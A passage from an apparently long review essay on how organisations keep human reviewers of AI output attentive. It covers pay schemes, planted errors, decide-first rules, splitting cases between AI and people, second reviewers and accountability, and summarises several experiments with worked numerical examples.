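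Yin and colleagues show that this holds for any pay that is linear in the number of correct outputs. To sustain a given effort, the expected payment must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on the effort. Paying more per correct output but auditing only a sample doesn't help, because the average reward stays the same. Test questions with known answers, which labelling companies already use, don't help either if the AI gets them right too.

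For other pay rules based on accuracy, such as a prize for a high score, the proven minimum is lower. If the reviewer doesn't mind risk, it is C × log(1/p), with a different constant. When p falls from 10% to 1%, this minimum only doubles, while the one for linear pay rises tenfold. (If she does mind risk, the minimum is μ⁻¹(C × log(1/p)), where μ converts money into its value to her.)

Both results depend on assumptions that an employer could try to avoid. Without the floor on pay, the employer could fine the reviewer 50 for each error she misses. At a 1% error rate, she would again choose an effort of 0.5, and the fines would cost her an average of 0.25 per output. Basic pay of 0.375 per output would cover both the fines and her effort, but few people would take a job in which one missed error cost them their pay for 133 outputs.

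The logarithmic minimum also assumes that the employer never adjusts the pay rule, because the proof requires the same rule to sustain effort at every error rate. Suppose instead that the employer pays 82 for a batch of 100 outputs, but only if all of them are right. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer's best effort is about 0.5 and she wins the prize 61% of the time, so the employer pays about 0.5 per output on average. If the employer doubles both the batch and the prize whenever the error rate halves, the cost per output stays about the same. But many reviewers would dislike this gamble, and the employer has to know every right answer in the batch before paying.

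Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They assume that AI reduces the effort needed for passable work by more than it reduces the effort needed for careful work. Suppose a worker's effort, measured in money, is 10 for careful work and 6 for passable work. Careful work always gives a good result, and passable work does so 80% of the time. If she is paid only for good results, she will work carefully only if a good result pays at least (10 − 6)/0.2, or 20. If AI cuts the effort to 9 for careful work and 3 for passable work, a good result has to pay at least 30. In their model, some firms respond by no longer asking for careful work.

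### Paying reviewers to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to make the AI wrong on purpose. In a known share ρ of tasks, the system shows an output that the employer knows to be wrong, and the reviewer earns a bonus b if she corrects it. She knows how common these planted errors are but not where they are, so she has to check everything to find them. Her best effort now satisfies

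ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

The reviewer's effort no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. If she doesn't mind risk, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying a bonus of 10 for each one she corrects gives an effort of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. She then corrects half the planted errors, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per output.

| To get an effort of 0.5 | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
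|---|---|---|
| Reward needed per correct output | 5 | 50 |
| Expected accuracy pay per output | 4.75 | 49.75 |
| Expected bonus per output with planted errors | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected bonus per real error corrected | 5.3 | 53 |

With planted errors, the bonus per output stays the same as the AI improves, but each real error that the reviewer corrects still costs ten times as much (last row), because there are a tenth as many, so at some point the organisation should stop checking.

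According to Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above κ/(c − r), where κ is the average time needed to find an error when there is one, c is the time lost if the error gets through, and r is the time needed to repair it. If κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 and r is 10, the cut-off is 0.85%. To be 95% confident that its AI's error rate is below that, an organisation would need to check 352 outputs and find no errors.

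### What researchers have tested on people

The minimum payments and the effort formula are mathematical results about a reviewer who fits the assumptions. Yin and colleagues also ran simulations, without human participants, in which simulated reviewers labelled survey and protein data. For equally precise estimates, their method cost about 80% less than the alternatives with the survey data and 70% less with the protein data. But the simulated reviewers followed the same kind of effort formula that the method assumes. In one variation they put in only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort, and the method still did better than the alternatives.

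Lijo tested an AI reviewer that checked figures in short company briefs. When he told the reviewer that the AI drafting the briefs made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before. This fits the idea that reviewers check less when they expect few errors, but an AI given explicit costs in its instructions may not behave like a person at work.

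The best human evidence on planting comes from four experiments that Becker and colleagues ran with students. In the first, 102 people looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. In another block, the researchers added 50 extra displays and showed participants the right answer after each. They either scattered these among the real displays, all with a T, or grouped them in the middle, half with a T. Both methods helped people find more of the Ts in the real displays. In the fourth experiment, which had two kinds of target, planting raised detection from 68.7% to 74.4%.

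Participants received course credit and no bonus for finding planted targets, so these experiments don't test Yin and colleagues' pay scheme. They suggest that planting can help without payment, by changing how often people expect to see a target. Detection rose even when participants got no feedback on the planted displays, although feedback seemed to help with the targets researchers planted less often.

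It is less clear whether planting improved people's skill. Becker and colleagues think it did, because detection rose without more false alarms. But false alarms were so rare that they couldn't calculate d'. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets in an earlier experiment raised both detections and false alarms, which looks more like a change in the criterion than in skill.

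Airports have used planted errors for years. A system called threat image projection inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags, and tells screeners afterwards that the threat was not real. Many countries require it, and EU rules require retraining for screeners who find too few of these images. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports with the system than at airports without it. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and detailed performance data are secret.

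Other experiments plant errors in AI output only to measure detection. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors (55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest), with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They also rarely revised their own ratings, even where they disagreed with the AI. An organisation that wants corrections should therefore pay reviewers a bonus for the right answer, not just for an objection. Experiments that vary the AI's error rate test more directly whether better AI makes people less careful. One experiment with recruiters did this by changing the quality of the AI.

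### How planting errors can go wrong

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. By their ratings, 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags.

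In Yin and colleagues' model, the reviewer's effort on a real output depends on how likely she thinks it is to contain a planted error. With a bonus of 10, her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4 if she puts that chance at 4% instead of 5%, and to zero if she can always tell which outputs contain planted errors. Her manager may not notice, because she would still find the planted errors. At the airport in the study, screeners found 88% of the projected threats, but this doesn't establish that they would find 88% of real ones. Planted errors are harder to recognise as planted if they are the AI's own past mistakes.

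Planted errors that don't resemble the real ones can also draw attention to the wrong things. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was of one kind, people found more of that kind but no more of the other. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes similar to the targets researchers planted most often, but did not inspect more of the display overall. A reviewer who keeps finding planted arithmetic mistakes might therefore get no better at noticing invented references.

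The organisation also has to remove every planted error that the reviewer misses. Suppose it plants errors in 50 of 1,000 outputs, the AI is wrong in 1% of the rest, and the reviewer catches half of each kind. She misses 25 planted errors and about five real ones. If nobody restores the original outputs, about 30 errors get through, compared with about ten if the organisation had used the AI without review. Software can restore the originals automatically, but it has to do so before anyone acts on the planted errors. A doctor who reads a planted diagnosis might start treatment straight away.

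Planted errors take time away from real work too. If 5% of what a reviewer sees is planted, she has to review 1,053 outputs to get through 1,000 real ones. She may also work more slowly. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, people took about 3.0 seconds to decide that a real display had no target when the block included extra displays, compared with 2.8 seconds when it didn't.

Finally, planting errors can make reviewers distrust a good AI. If the AI errs in 1% of tasks and errors are planted in another 5%, about 6% of the outputs are wrong. Even a reviewer who knows why can't tell which outputs are planted, so she will sensibly lower her criterion for all of them. The earlier reviewer with a d' of 2 thinks a missed error is as bad as ten false alarms. In 1,000 real outputs, she would catch about eight of the ten errors instead of four or five, but her false alarms would rise from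 16 to 109. This is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 27 times as bad as a false alarm.

The bonus can make this worse unless reviewers are also charged for false alarms. With planted errors in 5% of true-or-false tasks and a bonus of 10, a reviewer who reversed every answer would earn 0.5 per output, compared with 0.125 for honest checking after subtracting her effort. Yin and colleagues rule this out in their model by assuming that reviewers never change a correct output. Charging 0.5 per false alarm would reduce the earnings from reversing every answer to about 0.03 per output.

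### An experiment to test the mechanism

An experimenter can test whether planted errors keep people attentive by varying both the AI's natural error rate and whether errors are planted. Each participant reviews 200 real outputs, of which either 2% or 10% are wrong. Half the participants at each error rate also see ten extra outputs with planted errors, mixed in with the rest, and earn a bonus for correcting them. The instructions state how common both kinds of error are.

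The experimenter should score only natural errors, because otherwise a group that had merely learned to recognise the planted ones would look more attentive. She should also compare the groups on similar errors, even though participants see four natural errors at the low rate and twenty at the high rate. One solution is to give everyone four errors drawn at random from the same large pool and calculate the detection rate from only those four. These errors should appear in the second half of the task, after participants have had time to get used to how often the AI is wrong.

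If the paradox holds, people who see no planted errors should catch a smaller share of the four errors at the low error rate than at the high one. With planted errors and the bonus, that gap should shrink or disappear, so the test compares the gaps under the two conditions. Detecting a 10-point difference between the gaps takes about 308 people per group, twice the 154 needed to detect a simple 10-point rise, or roughly 1,230 people across the four groups.

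These four groups can't show why planting errors works, since people might check more because they want the bonus or because they expect more errors. Two more groups, one at each error rate, would separate these explanations. They would see the planted errors but receive the average bonus as a fixed payment, whether or not they catch any. If they do as well as the groups with the bonus, the organisation doesn't need a bonus scheme. The groups without planted errors should receive the same fixed payment, so that total pay doesn't differ much between groups.

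Both kinds of group with planted errors should learn about each error right after their decision, as airport screeners do. Nobody should get feedback on the real outputs, because constantly being told that the AI was right might make people less watchful.

The experimenter should also record false alarms and the time spent on real outputs. Afterwards, she can show participants a mix of natural and planted errors and ask them to guess which are which. If they do much better than chance, the planted errors need to be more like natural ones. It would also help to include some natural errors of a kind that she never plants, because Becker and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers may get no better at catching those.

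## Order of review, division of cases and second reviewers

An organisation that can't change what it pays its reviewers can still change when they see the AI's answer, which cases they get and how many reviewers check each case. These choices also affect how many hours reviewers spend, so experimenters have to measure time as well as errors.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's answer before forming their own view tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) analyzes the extreme case mathematically, though few real reviewers are this anchored. An algorithm ranks some options and shows its top few to a person, who picks one. If she takes the algorithm's ranking as the truth and ignores everything else she knows, the two together are always less accurate than the algorithm alone,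 because she adds no information and her departures from its first choice do more harm than good.

Rules that make people think before they accept an answer are called cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and a requirement to consider an alternative diagnosis. In the simplest version for AI, the reviewer decides first and can revise her decision after seeing the AI's answer. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) explains that this is meant to let her form her own view before the AI's answer can anchor her. Another version delays the AI's answer.

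*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested both versions on 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring online workers. They looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to choose first, or wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. (The waiting group read that the AI was processing the image. There was no real AI, so economists would count this as deception.)

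| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once almost never found the right ingredient, while about half of unaided people did. The forcing rules recovered a little under half of that loss but didn't improve accuracy over all questions. The last row follows from the other two because the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions. It suggests that people under a forcing rule made less use of good advice, though the five-point drop in that row could be due to chance. If the drop is real, and people behave the same way at other error rates, a forcing rule raises accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, it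 would lower accuracy by almost four points.

The three forcing rules did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't establish that order matters in itself. People may have done better because they slowed down. An experimenter could separate the effects of order and time by giving everyone the same total time and varying only when the AI's answer appears. The design could borrow from *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), which gave participants a fixed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per trial and included some trials with AI errors that they knew enough to correct.

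### Radiologists who decided first

*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who had a median of nine years' experience. They judged which of 33 possible findings appeared in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's estimates together with the X-ray, and eight made a provisional diagnosis first. The answers treated as correct came from a majority vote among 10 to 13 other experts per image. The researchers deliberately chose images on which those experts disagreed, so some of these answers are doubtful.

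A red triangle appeared beside any finding that the AI rated at least 60% likely. Ratings of 58% and 62% provide nearly the same evidence, so a jump in diagnoses at 60% suggests that people are reacting to the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates from the start reported 20% of the findings rated just below 60% and 48% of those rated just above. Radiologists who decided before seeing the estimates reported 25% and 40%. The triangle can't explain much of this 15-point jump, because these radiologists hardly changed their decisions after they saw it. The difference between the two jumps, about 13 percentage points, is therefore a better measure of anchoring than the full 28-point jump in the first group.

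Deciding first reduced anchoring but did not improve the diagnoses. Accuracy was 90% for those who decided first and 91% for the others, while the AI alone reached 94%. On the findings whose correct answers were most reliably known, those who decided first did better when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and worse when it was right (94% against 96%). The pattern is the same as with the meals, but with only 19 radiologists these differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers had selected 24 radiologists, and if they split them evenly, four of the twelve assigned to decide first dropped out, compared with one of the twelve others.

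The radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer about 5% of the time. This reluctance to change was weaker in *To Trust or to Think*, where participants still followed many wrong suggestions. *Who Goes First?* cites research on why people stick to a decision. The reasons include not wanting to waste effort already spent and feeling more regret after a reversal, even one that improved the outcome. Making people commit first may just anchor them to their own answer instead of the AI's.

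Deciding first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole task before comparing answers. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people took 48.3 seconds per statement without the AI's estimate and 44.6 seconds with it. A reviewer who decided first would need the 48.3 seconds plus time to reconsider. The procedure makes most sense where the AI is often wrong, people are often right, and they have time to do the work twice.

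### Giving people only some of the cases

The radiologists reviewed every finding, including the many on which the AI was more likely to be right than they were. An organisation could instead let the AI decide some cases alone and pass the rest to people, with or without its estimate. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the best division in a preregistered two-stage experiment. In the first stage, in July 2024, people judged statements while seeing the AI's estimate. The researchers used the results to choose five policies, which they tested on 2,000 new people in September 2024. Each person judged eight statements under each policy, with the policies in random order. Participants in both stages earned 35 cents per correct answer and a chance to win $20, which rose with the accuracy of their probability estimates.

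There are too many ways to divide the cases and to word what people see to test every possible policy. Agarwal and colleagues instead measure a single curve, V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI gives a probability x that the statement is true. They call it a sufficient statistic because, under their assumptions, the designer needs to know nothing else about people's behaviour.

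The first step is to calibrate the AI's estimates, and the second is to show them to people and plot people's accuracy at each estimate. People were 62% accurate when the AI's estimate was 50%, about 73% accurate when it was 24%, and 79% accurate when it was 81%.

The third step is to compare the curve with the AI working alone. If the AI calls a statement true whenever x is above 50%, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At 50% that is no better than a coin toss, so a person should decide. At 81% the AI is right 81% of the time and people only 79%, so the AI should decide. The highest accuracy available at each estimate is

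W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}

People did better than the AI between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI, because she could always copy it.

The fourth step is to decide what people should see on the cases they get. Suppose half of those cases have an estimate of 33% and half an estimate of 69%. People who see the exact figures are right on 67% of the first half and 69% of the second, or 68% overall. If they only learn that the average is 51%, they are right about 62% of the time. Exact figures are better here because V is convex, or curves upwards, so its average at two points is at least as high as its value midway between them. In other settings, V can curve downwards. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a more precise AI reduced recruiters' effort so much that accuracy fell.

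Finally, the designer averages the accuracy over the AI's estimates, weighted by how often it gives each one. This predicts how well any policy will do before anyone has tried it. The prediction assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on which other cases the AI decides alone.

### Which division won

The second stage tested those predictions. The times in the last column count statements that the AI decided alone as zero seconds.

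| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, no AI estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 s |
| People decide everything, exact AI estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 s |
| People decide everything, one of three AI estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 s |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 s |
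| AI decides confident cases, people the rest with its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 s |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, so results were worse when people decided every case, even with its help. The two policies that divided the cases were the most accurate and used less than half the human time. The difference between them was 0.2 points and not significant (p = 0.44). Once the AI has taken the cases it is confident about, its estimates on the others are all fairly close to 50% and are of little use to people.

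For every 1,000 statements, the winning policy took about five and a half hours of human work and gave 16 more right answers than the AI alone, or about 21 minutes per extra right answer. Having people decide every statement with the exact estimate took over twelve hours and gave ten fewer right answers than the AI alone.

The method's largest prediction error was for people working without the AI's estimate, who did 1.6 points better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think the statements on which the AI is confident are also a little easier for people, which the assumption behind V rules out. If the same cases are easy for an organisation's reviewers and its AI, the organisation should expect larger prediction errors and test a policy before relying on the prediction.

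The policy maximises the number of right answers, not the number of AI errors caught. By rough arithmetic, over 80 of every 1,000 statements would get a confident but wrong AI answer that nobody reviews. Sending the AI's confident answers to people would correct some errors but introduce more. Where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, the designer can measure a different curve that weights each by its harm. The resulting policy would probably send more cases to people.

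### Why people did worse than the AI's own estimate

People spent about 40% less time on statements with an AI estimate of 100% than on those with an estimate of 50%, but this reduced accuracy only slightly. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort lowered the accuracy of people's own research by about 0.1 points across all statements, and by 2.7 points on those with an AI estimate below 25%.

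Overconfidence did more harm. Of the statements people rated as definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues compared people's answers with and without the AI's estimate to work out how much weight people gave to their own research and to the AI. Judging the quality of their own research correctly would have raised people's accuracy by 1.7 points, while giving the AI its proper weight would have added only 0.1. The researchers did not preregister this analysis. By contrast, professional radiologists in an earlier study judged their own information well but gave the AI's too little weight.

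In this task, an organisation would gain little from having software combine the person's judgement with the AI's, even though software isn't overconfident. The best such combination that Agarwal and colleagues could build was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the winning policy.

### The effect of a better AI

A June 2025 draft by Agarwal and colleagues reports the same experiment and measured accuracies. The August 2026 version mainly adds an estimate of how the best division changes with a newer AI. With GPT-4o, the model in the experiment, 45.5% of statements would go to people. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web access, only 13.9% would, and most of those would be near the edges of the range, where people are only slightly better than the AI.

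Sol alone would be right 86.4% of the time, and the best division of cases between Sol and people would raise this to 86.7%. If people saw Sol's estimates and made every decision themselves, accuracy would be 83.0%, or 34 fewer right answers per 1,000 statements than Sol alone. Nobody has tested these figures on people. They assume that people would respond to a given estimate from Sol as they did to the same estimate from GPT-4o, but people might check an AI less if they know it is usually right.

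Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and found that the database's label was wrong or ambiguous for 12. Sol's accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, and people may be able to improve it even less than estimated.

### Whether two reviewers catch more than one

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4). Together they catch 84% if an objection from either is enough, but only 36% if both must object. Under the EU's two-person rule for biometric identification, one objection is enough, because both people must confirm a match.

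Letting either person object also adds false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs, the pair flags up to 19% of them. A single reviewer of the same skill could also catch more errors by becoming more suspicious. By the signal detection formulas, one who accepted 19% false alarms would catch about 74% of errors. At the same false alarm rate, the second person therefore adds about ten percentage points, rather than 24, to the share of errors caught.

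Misses are rarely unrelated, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones, and there are equally many of each. Each still catches 60% overall. Together they catch 99% of the easy errors but only 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. More generally, if r is the correlation between their misses, both miss an error with probability

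0.4 × 0.4 + r × 0.6 × 0.4

which gives a joint detection rate of 84% when r is 0, 75% when it is 0.375 and 60% when it is 1. Showing both reviewers the same wrong AI answer probably raises r, since it anchors them in the same direction. So does showing the second reviewer that the first has approved the output. An organisation that pays for two opinions should have each reviewer decide before seeing the other's verdict.

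Reviewers may also try less hard when someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. It doesn't take laziness to produce this. In the simple effort model from the discussion of rare errors, a reviewer who puts in effort e catches a share e of the errors, at a cost to herself of ½e². If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and she earns 6 for each correct final output, her best effort alone is 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. With a partner on the same terms, her effort matters only when the partner misses the error, so her best effort satisfies

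e = 6 × 0.1 × (1 − e)

which gives 0.375. Together they catch 1 − 0.625², or 61% of the errors. The employer pays the reward twice and gets one extra percentage point. Paying each reviewer for the errors that she catches herself, whether or not her partner catches them too, would restore her effort to 0.6 and the joint detection rate to 84%.

People seem to put in less effort when they work with an automated partner. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, randomly assigned automated co-workers to teams playing a cooperative game on a Nintendo Switch. Individual effort, trust within the team and overall team performance all fell, even though the AI played the game better than people did. The drop in performance was larger in the short term and among teams with low or medium skill, so practice may reduce it. The game requires moment-to-moment coordination, whereas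 two people checking the same document can work separately. The study is therefore better evidence that effort falls than of how many errors a second reviewer would miss.

### Hierarchical and self-managed teams

When reviewers work as a team, how they share responsibility can matter as well as their number. Krzywdzinski, Wotschack and colleagues (2025) compared hierarchical and self-managed teams in a simulated factory in *How team organization influences the ability to solve automation failures*. The teams ran automated machinery with help from an AI-based assistant and had to deal with automation failures. Self-managed teams produced more, made fewer errors, and communicated more often and better.

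Krzywdzinski and colleagues report that communication fully mediated the effect, meaning that once their statistical model accounted for how well a team communicated, whether it had a hierarchy made no further difference to its results. They suggest that a company could either adopt self-management or improve communication within its hierarchy. The experiment supports the first option better than the second, because the researchers varied the form of organisation but only observed the communication, and teams that are coping well may find it easier to talk. An experimenter could test the second option by randomly assigning half of a group of hierarchical teams to use a routine for sharing what they have noticed.

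This result is compatible with the advice to keep two reviewers apart, because the tasks differ. A factory team has to find the cause of a fault and fix it, and each member can know a different part of the answer. Two people who are only looking for mistakes gain more from working independently. A sensible compromise is for reviewers to record their objections separately and then discuss how to correct the output.

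### Comparing equal amounts of reviewer time

A second reviewer takes labour that the organisation could use in other ways. Suppose one person catches 60% of errors in 30 seconds per output and 70% in a minute, while two people with 30 seconds each catch 75%. Adding the second person raises detection by 15 percentage points, but giving the first person another 30 seconds would raise it by 10.

The experiments on order and division did not hold total reviewer time constant. In *To Trust or to Think*, the waiting rule added 30 seconds before each suggestion, so it changed the time as well as the order. The radiologists could take as long as they liked. Dividing the fact-checking cases improved accuracy while saving time, which makes the improvement more impressive, and an organisation could spend the hours saved on the difficult cases. *Deciding Fast and Slow* fixed the time for each trial,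 but only to study the effect of time itself. Krzywdzinski and colleagues compared ways of organising a team rather than the effect of adding a person.

An experimenter could fairly test the effect of adding a second reviewer with three groups. People in the first group review alone for 30 seconds per output, and people in the second review alone for a minute. People in the third work in pairs, spend 30 seconds each per output, and know that a partner is checking the same outputs. Comparing the pairs with the second group holds total review time per output constant. The pair is the unit of analysis, so if the third group needs 154 observations, it needs 308 people.

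The first group can also show how much of any shortfall comes from loafing. If its members all review the same outputs, the experimenter can pair them afterwards and count an error as caught if either person flagged it. Both members of an artificial pair are likely to miss the same hard errors, just as in a real pair, but neither could have relied on a partner. If the artificial pairs catch 75% of errors and the real pairs catch 66%, the nine-point difference is probably due to reduced effort.

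The second reviewer's value for money then depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the second reviewer spends 30 seconds on each of 1,000 outputs, raising detection from 60% to 75% takes over eight hours of extra work. At a 10% error rate, this catches 15 more errors, or one for every 33 minutes of work. At a 1% error rate, it catches only one or two more, at an average of more than five hours per error. An organisation with an accurate AI would probably do better to send a second reviewer only the outputs that the AI or the first reviewer was unsure about.

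## Accountability, required justification and being observed

A manager can check on the person reviewing an AI's output by scoring her results, reading her reasons or tracking how often she overrides the AI, instead of having a second person check the output again. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, distinguishes responsibility (the duty to complete a task) from accountability (the obligation to explain and justify one's decisions). What a reviewer has to explain probably affects which mistakes she makes.

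If a reviewer is accountable for her results, and both missed errors and false alarms count against her, her best response is to check more carefully. Her sensitivity should then rise, meaning she should catch more errors without raising more false alarms. If she is accountable for her process, such as whether she opened the file and compared the figures, she will improve only if those steps expose the AI's errors.

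If a reviewer has to justify only her departures from the AI, the extra effort should raise her criterion for objecting, reducing both detections and false alarms. If a manager who decides whether she gets more work is watching, the effect depends on what she thinks the manager wants. She would object less if she thinks the manager trusts the AI, and more, even to correct output, if she thinks the manager sees agreement as laziness.

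### Accountability in simulated flights

In the best-known experiment on this question, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) made participants accountable for different parts of their work with an automated aid. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, describes the result as a reduction in omission and commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

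*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on related experiments, describes the kind of flight task the group used and how common these errors were without an accountability rule. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while monitoring a map and four gauges. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

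Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, so there were plenty of errors for accountability to prevent. They thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so too much faith in the aid doesn't explain these errors. The aid still helped overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 without it.

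The evidence from professionals is weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had trained pilots fly airline-style cockpit scenarios, and their accountability treatment had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more, but this finding emerged only in a later analysis, and conscientiousness may explain both the feeling and the checking. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise found less bias among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance. Announcing an accountability rule may add little for people who already feel accountable, or may fail to make others feel that way.

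Wilkins found only one other published experiment on accountability and automation that measured errors. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), Shah and Bliss gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. According to Wilkins, accountability again reduced errors. But if half the students were in each accountability group, the experiment had 80% power to detect only large differences, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

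In Wilkins's own experiment, 40 people shared resources with an automated partner in a computer game. Half expected to be interviewed about their decisions, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The first group shared more, but accountability may not be the only reason, since people who think nobody is recording the game may not take it seriously. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* also reports that people who expected to justify their strategy to the experimenters shared more with an AI partner and took longer. Neither result shows whether people who expect to explain their decisions catch more of an AI's mistakes.

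### Writing reasons for someone to read

*Effects of Rater Accountability* tested written justification in performance appraisal, without AI. In the experiment, 247 students watched videos of four simulated subordinates and rated their work. The researchers set each subordinate's true score by varying the proportion of good and bad incidents in the videos. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated the subordinates more accurately.

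But the same requirement also made students more responsive to a hint. Among those who heard that the subordinates' previous ratings had been too low, the accountable students gave higher ratings than the others. A reviewer who knows her manager thinks staff override the AI too often might likewise find reasons to accept its output. Hall (2015) reviews research on felt accountability and lists flawed performance evaluations and wasted resources among its harmful effects.

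Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people know about it before they decide and don't know their audience's views. An organisation could therefore tell reviewers in advance that they will have to give reasons, and have those reasons read by someone whose opinion of the AI the reviewers don't know.

*The social context of accountability* separates accountability for reasons from accountability for results. Some participants expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, and others expected a reward for matching the true scores. Half also heard that the supervisor had rated the person they were rating negatively. An AI experiment could use all three treatments, replacing the supervisor's rating with the manager's view of the AI.

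### Rejecting good advice to look competent

Two experiments by David Almog tested what happens when reviewers know that someone will see how much they rely on AI. In both, people classified fifty blurred photographs like those in Holstein and colleagues' experiment. They answered first, then saw the recommendation of an AI they knew was right 85% of the time. If the recommendation differed from their answer, they could keep their answer or switch to the AI's, but couldn't choose a third.

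For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 people with relevant experience through the freelancing website Upwork and analysed data from 449 of them. Everyone earned $10, and 30% would be offered $20 to repeat the job, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist. In the control group, the specialist saw only how many final answers each worker got right. In the treated groups, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be when repeating the task with the same AI.

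Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, removed the career incentive. The 220 participants, recruited on Prolific, earned $7, plus $5 if their final answer on one randomly chosen image was right. They all had to join a short video call to learn whether they had won the $5. The treated group also expected the caller to compare their use of AI with the average. The caller's opinion could not affect participants' pay.

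| | Upwork, use hidden | Upwork, use visible | Prolific, no review of use | Prolific, use reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 55.3% | 56.1% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Final answer right | 79.1% | 76.4% | 80.9% | 78.2% |

In both experiments, people switched their answers less often when someone would see their AI use, and their final accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. Both changes were statistically significant. First-answer accuracy did not change significantly, although the Upwork workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers when their AI use was visible. All four groups did worse than the AI alone.

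Almog's model explains why someone might knowingly give up accuracy. A worker who cares only about being right should switch whenever the AI is more likely to be right than she is. If she expects the observer to penalise switching, she should switch only when her confidence is below

κ − λ

where κ is the AI's accuracy and λ is the expected penalty for a switch, measured in correct answers. To see how large the penalty might be, Almog had rehired workers score one another's profiles, with part of their pay depending on the future accuracy of a worker they were likely to have scored highly. One percentage point more AI use lowered a profile's score by 0.36 points, while one point more accuracy raised it by about one. With a λ of 0.36, a worker should switch only if she is less than 49% sure. If she is 60% sure, she keeps her own answer, though the AI's has an 85% chance of being right.

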